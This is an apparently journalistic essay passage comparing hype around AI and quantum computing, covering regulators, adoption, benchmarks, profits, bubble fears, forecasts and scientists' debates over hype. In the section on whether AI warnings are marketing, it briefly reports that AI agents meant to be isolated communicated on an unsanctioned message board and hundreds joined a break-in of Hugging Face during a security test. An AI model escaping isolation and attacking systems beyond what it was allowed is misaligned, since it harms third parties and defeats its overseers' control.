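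Holland & Knight (2026), the law firm where Fleischaker works, reports that the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. The SEC is looking more closely at AI. Its enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026). According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the agency is also targeting people who use AI to deceive social media users.

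Some cases involve no technology company. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes an SEC lawsuit against two shell companies over a supposed AI platform for trading cryptocurrency. The companies allegedly impersonated advisers from real financial firms in WhatsApp groups, offered trading signals that did not exist, and took $12.5 million from more than 300 people, an average of about $40,000 each.

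US regulators do not appear to have brought a similar series of cases over false claims to use quantum computers. Customers would find such claims hard to detect, because many services divide the work between quantum and ordinary computers. A company could run a trivial calculation on a quantum computer, do the rest on ordinary ones and truthfully call the product "quantum-powered".

### What AI can already do

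Aaronson's comments explain why sceptics cannot treat AI and quantum computing alike. When a reader joked that HSBC's trial was a welcome break from inflated claims about AI in business, he replied that nowadays "many of them might well be true". Judging an AI claim therefore means looking at what the company did and at the data. He considers quantum speedups so specialised, and press releases about them so often misleading, that readers can learn to recognise the warning signs. Aaronson worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, so he knows both fields from the inside. Relying on warning signs suits business claims about quantum computing for now, but it would miss the first genuine one.

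The plainest difference between AI and quantum computing is the number of users. OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users by July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom over 100 million paid, or about one in twelve, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter, with national rates as high as 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates. By contrast, McKinsey counted only about 300 organisations working with quantum companies.

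Researchers can also test AI on the same questions year after year. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) contains very difficult questions from many disciplines, and the best model in the paper scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, so some of the improvement may come from looking things up or running calculations, though people also use AI this way at work. In October, Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, measured 68% for another Anthropic model on a refined version of the exam.

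Quantum computing has no equivalent of this record. A model that answers an exam question has done the task, and anyone with the answer key can check the result. Leaked questions can inflate an exam score, but later work cannot overturn it in the way that a better classical simulation can overturn a claim of quantum advantage.

### Why so few companies report higher profits

AI's high test scores have not yet brought most companies higher profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 37% said it had added anything to operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it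 had no obvious reason to understate these figures.

80% of respondents also said that AI had made them personally more productive. Both findings can be true. Suppose 800 employees each save an hour a week for 46 working weeks a year, and an hour of their time costs $50. The company gains time worth $1.84 million a year and, at $30 a month per employee, spends $288,000 on AI subscriptions. Its accounts will show only the $288,000 unless the employees use the extra hours to produce something customers will buy, or the company cuts its wage bill.

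People can also misjudge how much time they save. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, 16 experienced programmers estimated that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they had actually been 19% slower. The tools were much weaker than today's, so the trial does not show how AI affects programmers' speed now, but it is a good reason not to treat the 80% as a measurement.

Respondents reported lower costs from AI most often in supply chains, customer service and manufacturing, though most of the savings were 10% or less. Nearly a third said their organisation had decided against buying some software because AI coding tools let staff build it themselves. About a fifth said the running costs of AI limited how much they used it.

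Executives have also overestimated AI's effect on jobs. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. Even so, 39% expected one in the following year. The UK companies in EY's 2022 survey similarly overestimated quantum computing, but the 14% that reported a reduction at least had an AI product to replace work with.

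### Is there an AI bubble?

The argument for an AI bubble is that companies are spending faster than customers' gains can justify, which could make AI a bad investment even if the technology works. The Next Web's *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) put the five biggest data-centre builders' planned capital spending for 2026 at more than $650 billion, about 50 times what investors put into quantum start-ups in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that AI investment had reached 3.6% of US economic output, compared with 2.2% for nineteenth-century railways.

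Critics also worry about suppliers funding their own customers. Nvidia announced in 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid anything. The arrangement is sound if the AI company later earns enough from its own users. If it doesn't, the chip maker has in effect traded its chips for shares that have lost their value.

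Goldman Sachs's chief equity strategist, Peter Oppenheimer, argued that growing profits supported the share prices of the large AI companies, which had not been true of many dot-com companies. His argument was good for the established technology firms but weaker for AI companies that were still losing money and for projects that relied on debt. By 20 November 2026, the S&P 500 index of large US companies had fallen 10% from its record, led by AI shares.

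Nobody can reliably predict when a bubble will burst. Marco Grotteria and Phillip Othen analysed about 486,000 market-related articles from The Economist, going back to 1843, and put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at about 97%. Historically, though, only 5.7% of the bubbles identified this way were followed by a major crash within six months, compared with the 20% chance implied by the articles. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, expected AI to pay off overall, as cars and televisions had, even though most people involved in those industries did badly.

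A crash in AI would do far more damage than one in quantum computing. Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in one day in January 2025, some 45 times IonQ's entire market value in October 2026. Lenders have also financed much of the AI expansion, so they would share the losses. Quantum companies raise money mainly by selling shares, so their shareholders would bear most of the losses.

### Were experts or the public closer?

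AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and compared them with about 1,000 AI experts. It found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years (*AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows*, 2025). While 51% of the public were more concerned than excited, 15% of the experts were. Rossi (2026), in *When experts and the public see AI differently*, notes that the gap was wide for medicine, schools and jobs but narrow in areas that depend on trust. Pew's latest survey, in June 2026, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021.

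These answers cannot show who was right about what AI could do, because a person who expects AI to become extremely capable may be more worried for that reason. Experts also earn their living from AI, which may make them hopeful about its effects.

Forecasts of specific abilities are easier to check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make monthly predictions. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and policy researchers, but *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports no systematic differences between these groups. The experts expected much faster progress than the public did, but much slower progress than the leaders of the top AI companies.

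AI has so far advanced faster than many experts expected. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave it 2.3%. Systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The specialists and superforecasters still did substantially better than educated members of the public across the tournament's 38 near-term questions.

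AI has since moved well beyond school contests in mathematics. In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics (*Wave 2*, 2025). A year later OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow.

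Experts predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than the public did, but both were too cautious. AI company leaders, who had the most to sell, were right about the direction and often about the speed. Nearly the opposite happened in quantum computing, where BCG cut its near-term estimate by at least 90% in three years. Always discounting sellers' claims would have worked badly for judging AI's abilities, but rather better for judging its effect on jobs and profits.

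### Are warnings about AI a form of marketing?

Some critics argue that AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous, since a technology that might end the world must be powerful. In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel gave the name "criti-hype" to a related habit among critics. He argued that they often accept a seller's exaggerated claims about a technology but treat them as bad news instead of good. For example, someone who warns that social media companies can control people's minds is repeating what those companies tell advertisers.

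In 2026, for example, the FTC took action against CMG over claims it made to businesses about its AI advertising services (DLA Piper, 2026). The proposed orders would forbid the defendants to misrepresent how they collect and use voice data. Journalists had earlier reported with alarm on CMG's sales pitch, which said it could target adverts using conversations picked up by people's devices. Anyone who repeated those reports as fact helped advertise a service whose description the FTC now considers deceptive.

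The suspicion about AI companies also has some historical basis. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of any. The caution may have been sincere, but it also brought a great deal of publicity. Warnings can also help a company by encouraging rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow, or by drawing attention away from present harms such as biased decisions.

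The danger that AI companies describe is not only a sales message, because METR, an outside investigator, has also found ample evidence of it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. California later sued OpenAI over the break-in, so it is unlikely that the company planned it as marketing.

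METR also concluded in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A company that used danger to sell its products would have had good reason to overstate that effect. However, METR depends on the companies for access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can confirm only some of the warnings so far.

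People who leave an AI company lose most of any benefit from its marketing. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, at the risk of losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and called the company's culture "broken".

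Resignations are good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong, and most of Coxon's colleagues, who had the same information, stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, a personal estimate of something nobody can measure. He also judged the company's current models to be low-risk, which someone trying to sell them as frighteningly powerful would be unlikely to say.

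The marketing argument is therefore a fair reason to ask for evidence, but not to dismiss a warning that is supported by evidence. The same applies when companies that sell protection against quantum code-breaking warn about it.

### What "quantum AI" borrows from each

The phrase "quantum AI" can mean using AI to improve quantum computers or using quantum computers to improve AI. The first already works in some areas. AI programs help identify errors in quantum hardware, and an AI system found the 2026 proof about the limits of quantum speedups. Marketing usually refers to the second, for which there is much less evidence. It relies on customers knowing that AI is useful and expecting quantum computing to add enormous power, which few of them can check.

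In a typical example from 2025, researchers at IonQ added a small quantum circuit to a language model already trained on ordinary computers, to help it sort sentences by sentiment, such as positive or negative. The combined system was up to 3.14% more accurate than classical versions of similar size. Most of its ability came from the language model, which processed the sentences before the quantum circuit received anything. The comparison with models of similar size was also lenient, because a company that wanted more accuracy could enlarge the classical part at little cost. The study included simulated quantum circuits, which ordinary computers can run.

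BMO's feature-selection trial of November 2026 is a more recent case. The problem is easy to present as an impressive use of quantum computing because there are so many ways to choose columns from a dataset. There are about a trillion combinations with 40 columns and about 10³⁰ with 100.

Aaronson, answering a reader's question about AI, said that with known methods of error correction, Grover's search becomes worthwhile only when there are trillions of candidates, which is about the number of combinations for 40 columns. For 100 columns, a Grover search would need close to 10¹⁵ steps, which would take nearly 300 years at 10 microseconds each. Nobody would search all the combinations on either a classical or a quantum computer. Both approaches use shortcuts, so BMO's method has to beat the best classical shortcut rather than an exhaustive search.

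Aaronson expects larger speedups for some problems in optimisation and machine learning, and calls finding them one of the great research topics in quantum algorithms. Until researchers find them, a customer can test a quantum AI product by replacing its quantum part with an ordinary program that costs the same and comparing the results.

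## Does hype help or harm the science?

Researchers working on better quantum algorithms and machines need salaries and laboratories for many years before anyone has a useful product to sell. Some of them think hype has helped to pay for this work. Others think it wastes money and talent, and that disappointed investors and governments will eventually stop funding honest research along with the hyped projects.

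### The case for hype

*Quantum Computing @ MIT* (Vasconcelos, 2020) reports a 2018 interview with William Oliver, who builds superconducting qubits there. Oliver said that hype had made the public aware of the technology and helped persuade funding agencies to support it. His example was the National Quantum Initiative, a $1.2 billion programme that the US Congress approved that year.

He also explained why the field needs outside money for so long. Makers of vacuum tubes and transistors could sell them for radios and amplifiers, and spend the revenue on better ones. Superconducting qubits have no such market, except perhaps in sensing. The field therefore has to rely on funders who expect it to succeed later, which makes some promotion hard to avoid.

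Tara Roberson, a science communication researcher who worked at an Australian centre for quantum research, considers in *Can hype be a force for good?* whether hype can do more than distort. In an interview for The Quantum Insider's *The Good, The Bad and The Inevitable*, she called hype inevitable in new fields, because visions of the future guide research and attract money and allies. An exciting claim also draws in people who may object to it, so it can start a public discussion before the technology exists. In a lecture reported by Leiden University (2023), she said hype is often a deliberate way to win support and set priorities.

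Roberson does not defend deception. She wants quantum researchers to be more open about risks and timelines, and she cites the exaggerated claims about stem cells in the 2000s, which researchers have linked to patients travelling abroad for treatment. By Intemann's test, a physicist who describes an exciting possibility and admits the doubts may not be hyping, so part of the disagreement is about what "hype" means.

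Ezratty (2022), in *Mitigating the quantum hype*, accepts that hype attracts talent and drives innovation, but says it works only if scientists and vendors keep delivering progress after expectations peak. They have kept delivering on hardware. In 2018 Oliver hoped that somebody would demonstrate the surface code on 17 to 49 superconducting qubits within five years, and Google did so in 2023. But much of the promotion was about finance, logistics and machine learning, where progress has been much slower.

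### The case against

Sankar Das Sarma, a physicist at the University of Maryland with more than 100 papers on quantum computing, supports the field but objects to how people sell it. In *Quantum computing has a hype problem* (2022), he wrote that no technical paper convincingly showed that small quantum computers could significantly improve trading, hedging or risk evaluation, yet several investment banks had joined in the hype. He asked researchers at start-ups how noisy machines would solve hard practical problems. He took their answers to mean that nobody quite understands why classical machine learning works, so a quantum computer might do it faster. He called this "hoping for the best, not technology".

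Some of his pessimism about hardware is now out of date. He thought breaking RSA would take "many millions if not billions of qubits", but three years later Gidney estimated that it would take fewer than a million. His remarks on finance have held up better, since HSBC's bond trial did not show a gain from the quantum calculation itself.

Das Sarma's Maryland colleague Victor Galitski had gone further in a 2021 essay, which Zaiku's *Is Quantum Computing Hype Bad for Science and Investors?* (2021) reproduces. He called the boom an "intellectual" Ponzi scheme, after the frauds that pay early investors with later investors' money. He argued that governments and companies were spending because their rivals were, and that physicists could improve their prospects by renaming old work. In his example, an experiment published as the "observation" of some behaviour in a material would appear in a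 modest journal, but calling it a "quantum simulation" would get it into a prestigious one and bring press coverage and perhaps investors.

Galitski expected talented people to leave work they were good at, and feared that an eventual collapse would damage the reputation of science as a whole. He also thought fraud was possible, because a customer who rents a small quantum computer through the cloud cannot easily tell whether an ordinary computer produced the answer. A cheap laptop could simulate 20 qubits, since describing them takes about a million amplitudes, or roughly 17 megabytes. He gave no example of such fraud. Zaiku, which was itself working on quantum software, endorsed his concerns and estimated, with unjustifiable precision, that a useful machine was at best about 20.7 years away.

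In August 2022 the Oxford physicist Nikita Gourianov made this argument to investors in the Financial Times. Tangermann, in *Oxford Physicist Unloads on Quantum Computing Industry*, quotes his claim that the industry's small revenue came mostly from "consulting missions" to teach other companies how quantum computers would help them. Gourianov thought money was coming in mainly because of "the fanfare" and would dry up when the bubble popped. In The Next Web's blunter summary, *Oxford scientist says greedy physicists have overhyped quantum computing* (2022), physicists had oversold the technology so that venture capitalists would pay them private-sector salaries for academic research.

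### The industry's reply to Gourianov

Simon Benjamin, an Oxford professor who co-founded the company Quantum Motion, replied to Gourianov in the Financial Times with *Separating quantum hype from quantum reality* (2022). He began by saying that he was far from objective. He agreed that quantum companies generally made no money, but said this was normal for firms still doing research. Gourianov had cited a paper that found no evidence yet of an exponential advantage in calculating molecules' lowest energies, but Benjamin pointed out that it drew no conclusion about simulating how molecules change over time. He also argued that investors should value Shor's algorithm as proof that these machines can do something otherwise impossible, even though new encryption would make code-breaking unprofitable.

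This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the field is nothing but hype, but it gives the consultancies less support. Benjamin said most businesses could relax about becoming "quantum ready", because "the bus is still being built". He also warned that a machine with millions of qubits might fill a large building and serve one user at a time, a problem Gourianov's critics seldom mention.

Computing's *Quantum hype accusations* collected replies from others with a stake in the industry. Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, said some promotion was necessary to "drive critical funding". She and Gourianov agree that publicity brings in money but differ over whether it is well spent. She also imagined businesses instantly calculating millions of supply-chain scenarios, although the best speedup known for most such problems is quadratic.

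Skip Sanzeri of the security company QuSecure argued that no new industry would develop if investors demanded proof of usefulness first. That is fair, but he then asked readers to trust the "very smart people" at large technology companies and in governments, who he said were investing hundreds of billions of dollars. Estimates of actual spending are far lower. *Quantum Computing in Industrial Environments* (Osaba, Perez Delgado and colleagues, 2025) puts public investment at about $15 billion in China and nearly $4 billion in the United States, and McKinsey's broadest figure for the industry in 2025 was also about $15 billion.

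In *That Financial Times QC skepticism piece*, Aaronson agreed with much of Gourianov's article but thought it would leave readers with a false impression. He said that building quantum computers would be as scientifically important as building the James Webb telescope, even if they had no applications. He was happy that the money now matched that importance but unhappy that it often came for the wrong reasons. A commenter, Mario Livio, replied that in that case governments should pay for the work instead of misled investors. Aaronson's argument does not address this objection, since most people who buy shares want a profit, while a government can choose to pay for knowledge.

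### What happened to teaching and funding

For *How media hype affects our physics teaching* (2023), Meyer, Passante and colleagues interviewed six instructors of quantum computing courses in the summer of 2021. They didn't ask about the media, but all six instructors brought up hype and said it was a large part of why students enrolled. Students also arrived with false ideas, and one instructor spent a lot of time addressing the belief that a quantum computer follows every path simultaneously.

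Instructors also had to decide what to teach, and only Shor's algorithm appeared in all six courses. "Carl" left out quantum machine-learning algorithms with no proven speedup for the same reason he did not cover "cold fusion and homeopathy". "Franz" doubted that Grover's search had any practical value, but taught it because he found it beautiful.

The instructors' answers are more convincing because nobody prompted them, but six people who teach optional courses cannot show how common the problem is. Meyer and colleagues did not test any students, and nobody knows whether those who came because of hype learned less or whether they stayed in the field.

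Osaba and colleagues report that private investment fell by 50% in North America in 2023 but rose by 3% in Europe. They attribute the fall partly to higher interest rates, the appeal of AI to investors, and lower expectations of near-term usefulness. They also mention the closure of Zapata AI, one of the first quantum software companies. It shut in October 2024, about six months after going public through a SPAC.

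Worldwide investment in quantum start-ups recovered in 2024 and by 2025 was far above its 2022 level. The earlier fall, which for a while looked like the collapse Gourianov had predicted, came when technology investment in general was dropping, so disappointment with quantum computing may have had little to do with it. The critics could still be right, since a larger boom could end in a larger crash. But they gave no date for one, so their forecast, like those of consultancies, is hard to test.

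It is also unclear how much of the funding was due to hype. According to Vasconcelos, the US government first invited research proposals on quantum information in 1996, two years after Shor published his algorithm and three years before D-Wave was founded. A proven result that mattered to national security was enough to start public funding without commercial promotion. Hype may have made the later sums much bigger, but there is no comparable case without hype to measure this against.

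The evidence on talent is weaker still. Oliver saw commercial interest as good for MIT's students, many of whom do not want academic careers, while Galitski saw it as a drain on science. Neither offered figures. The nearest comparison is with human genetics, where decades of hype paid for excellent work, according to a comment by Daniel Weissman on one of Aaronson's blog posts. He thought the hype had probably been good overall, but that it had drawn attention away from microbes and crops, which are harder to hype. Quantum sensing, which scientists promote far less than quantum computing, may have lost attention in a similar way.

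### Must a scientist prevent misreadings?

At a conference panel in November 2024, Aaronson and Edward Farhi argued about whether hype helps or harms the science, and Aaronson and colleagues later published the discussion. Farhi, who works at Google, co-invented QAOA, a quantum heuristic for optimisation problems that has more than 4,000 citations.

Aaronson complained of a steady stream of papers on subjects such as quantum finance, many of which never compare the quantum method with the best classical one. Investors, funders and journalists see them and assume there must be a quantum advantage, since otherwise nobody would have written them. He argued that authors should therefore not only avoid false statements but also "anticipate and head off" misreadings. Farhi called this Aaronson's own burden. "I do not care what people take away from my papers," he said, adding that he cared whether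 the papers were correct.

Farhi had good reason to think it far too narrow to judge a paper only by whether its algorithm beats the best classical one. Researchers have found, for example, that the best settings for QAOA follow the same curves in different problems. This is interesting in itself, and it saves work for anyone running the algorithm. If journals published only speedups, theorists would lose many of the intermediate results that might lead to one.

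But Aaronson said people were free to study any question. He just wanted them to state the limits in the abstract, for instance that an algorithm works only on specially structured problems. An author can do this in one sentence. The remaining disagreement is whether a specialist writing for other specialists owes anything to outsiders who will predictably hear about the paper.

Investor pitches are the best test of that question. Aaronson said companies had gone public, or approached investors, with claims about uses such as image and handwriting recognition, and that some defended the claims by saying there were papers about them. He named no companies, and nobody seems to have counted how often this happens. Papers do provide material for such claims, since more than half of the uses that Karami and Cramer found in highly cited papers were vague. An investor who cannot follow a paper may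 learn only that it exists. With such an investor, a correct paper that doesn't discuss classical methods is as useful to a salesperson as one that proves a speedup, which strongly supports Aaronson's argument.

HSBC's trial shows the limits of Farhi's remedy, which covers only what scientists write in their papers. The bank's announcement left out the paper's main caveat, even though it quoted one of the paper's authors. Honest caveats in a paper are not enough when a promoter can ignore them, or when a scientist who wrote the paper also presents the result to the public.

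Money gives experts a reason not to challenge hype. In *QC ethics and hype* (2021), Aaronson wrote that to have a chance at the new riches, an expert need only express optimism about quantum computing, "or at least, not object too strongly when others say that". He said that recognised leaders of the field, including some of his friends, were working for companies that made wildly exaggerated claims. He admitted that he too had accepted fees for consulting, giving talks at hedge funds and advising a few start-ups, though he said he was paid to dispel hype.

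### Attempts at correction

In spring 2019 an anonymous Twitter account called Quantum Bullshit Detector began replying to claims about quantum technology, usually with the single word "Bullshit". Its early targets included claims that quantum computers would speed up AI, manage banks' risks and break all encryption, Chen writes in *Quantum Bullshit Detector*. According to WIRED (2019), the account went on to condemn papers in Nature, one of Chen's own articles and Google's 2019 experiment. Computerworld's *The memelords and bullshit-sniffers fighting hype in quantum computing* says that most of its verdicts were about media coverage.

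A one-word verdict cannot tell readers what is wrong with a claim. Google's chip, for example, did perform its calculation, and the serious dispute was about the claim that a classical supercomputer would need 10,000 years to do the same. The account told people who questioned its verdicts that it "cannot debate you". Aaronson (2019), in *Just says in P*, thought the account "pretty well-calibrated" so far but noted that it had given few verdicts, and called vigilante justice "a high-risk affair".

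*Is Quantum Tech All Hype?* (Joury, 2021) reports that a young quantum company bought the account in early 2021 and that the account soon shut down. A successor that decided its verdicts by Twitter poll attracted less attention. The sale needs confirmation, because Joury also says that Aaronson had revealed himself as the person behind the account and that his real name is David J. Bruton. Aaronson's university chair carries that name, and Aaronson wrote in April 2019 that he had not seen the account before.

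Signed, detailed corrections have not obviously done better with the public. In *Review of Vivek Wadhwa’s Washington Post column on quantum computing*, Aaronson criticised Wadhwa for using the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, as an example of something quantum computers solve quickly. No known quantum algorithm does so. Three years later, in 2021, Aaronson was still hearing that quantum computers would solve it. In *Before we start on quantum*, he puts some of the blame on listeners, who turn the same explanation into either "it'll change everything" or "it's all hype".

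Investors do not seem to have been deterred either. They put far more money into quantum start-ups in 2025 than before the essays by Galitski, Das Sarma and Gourianov appeared. Ezratty wrote that trust in quantum shares rested on "buzz and beliefs". The critics may have persuaded some individuals, but no study has examined this.

Corrections have influenced researchers more clearly when the critic could show a competing result. After Manabe, Gu and Pan simulated IBM's July 2026 sampling experiment, IBM and the University of Chicago redesigned it, and the three critics became co-authors of the new paper.
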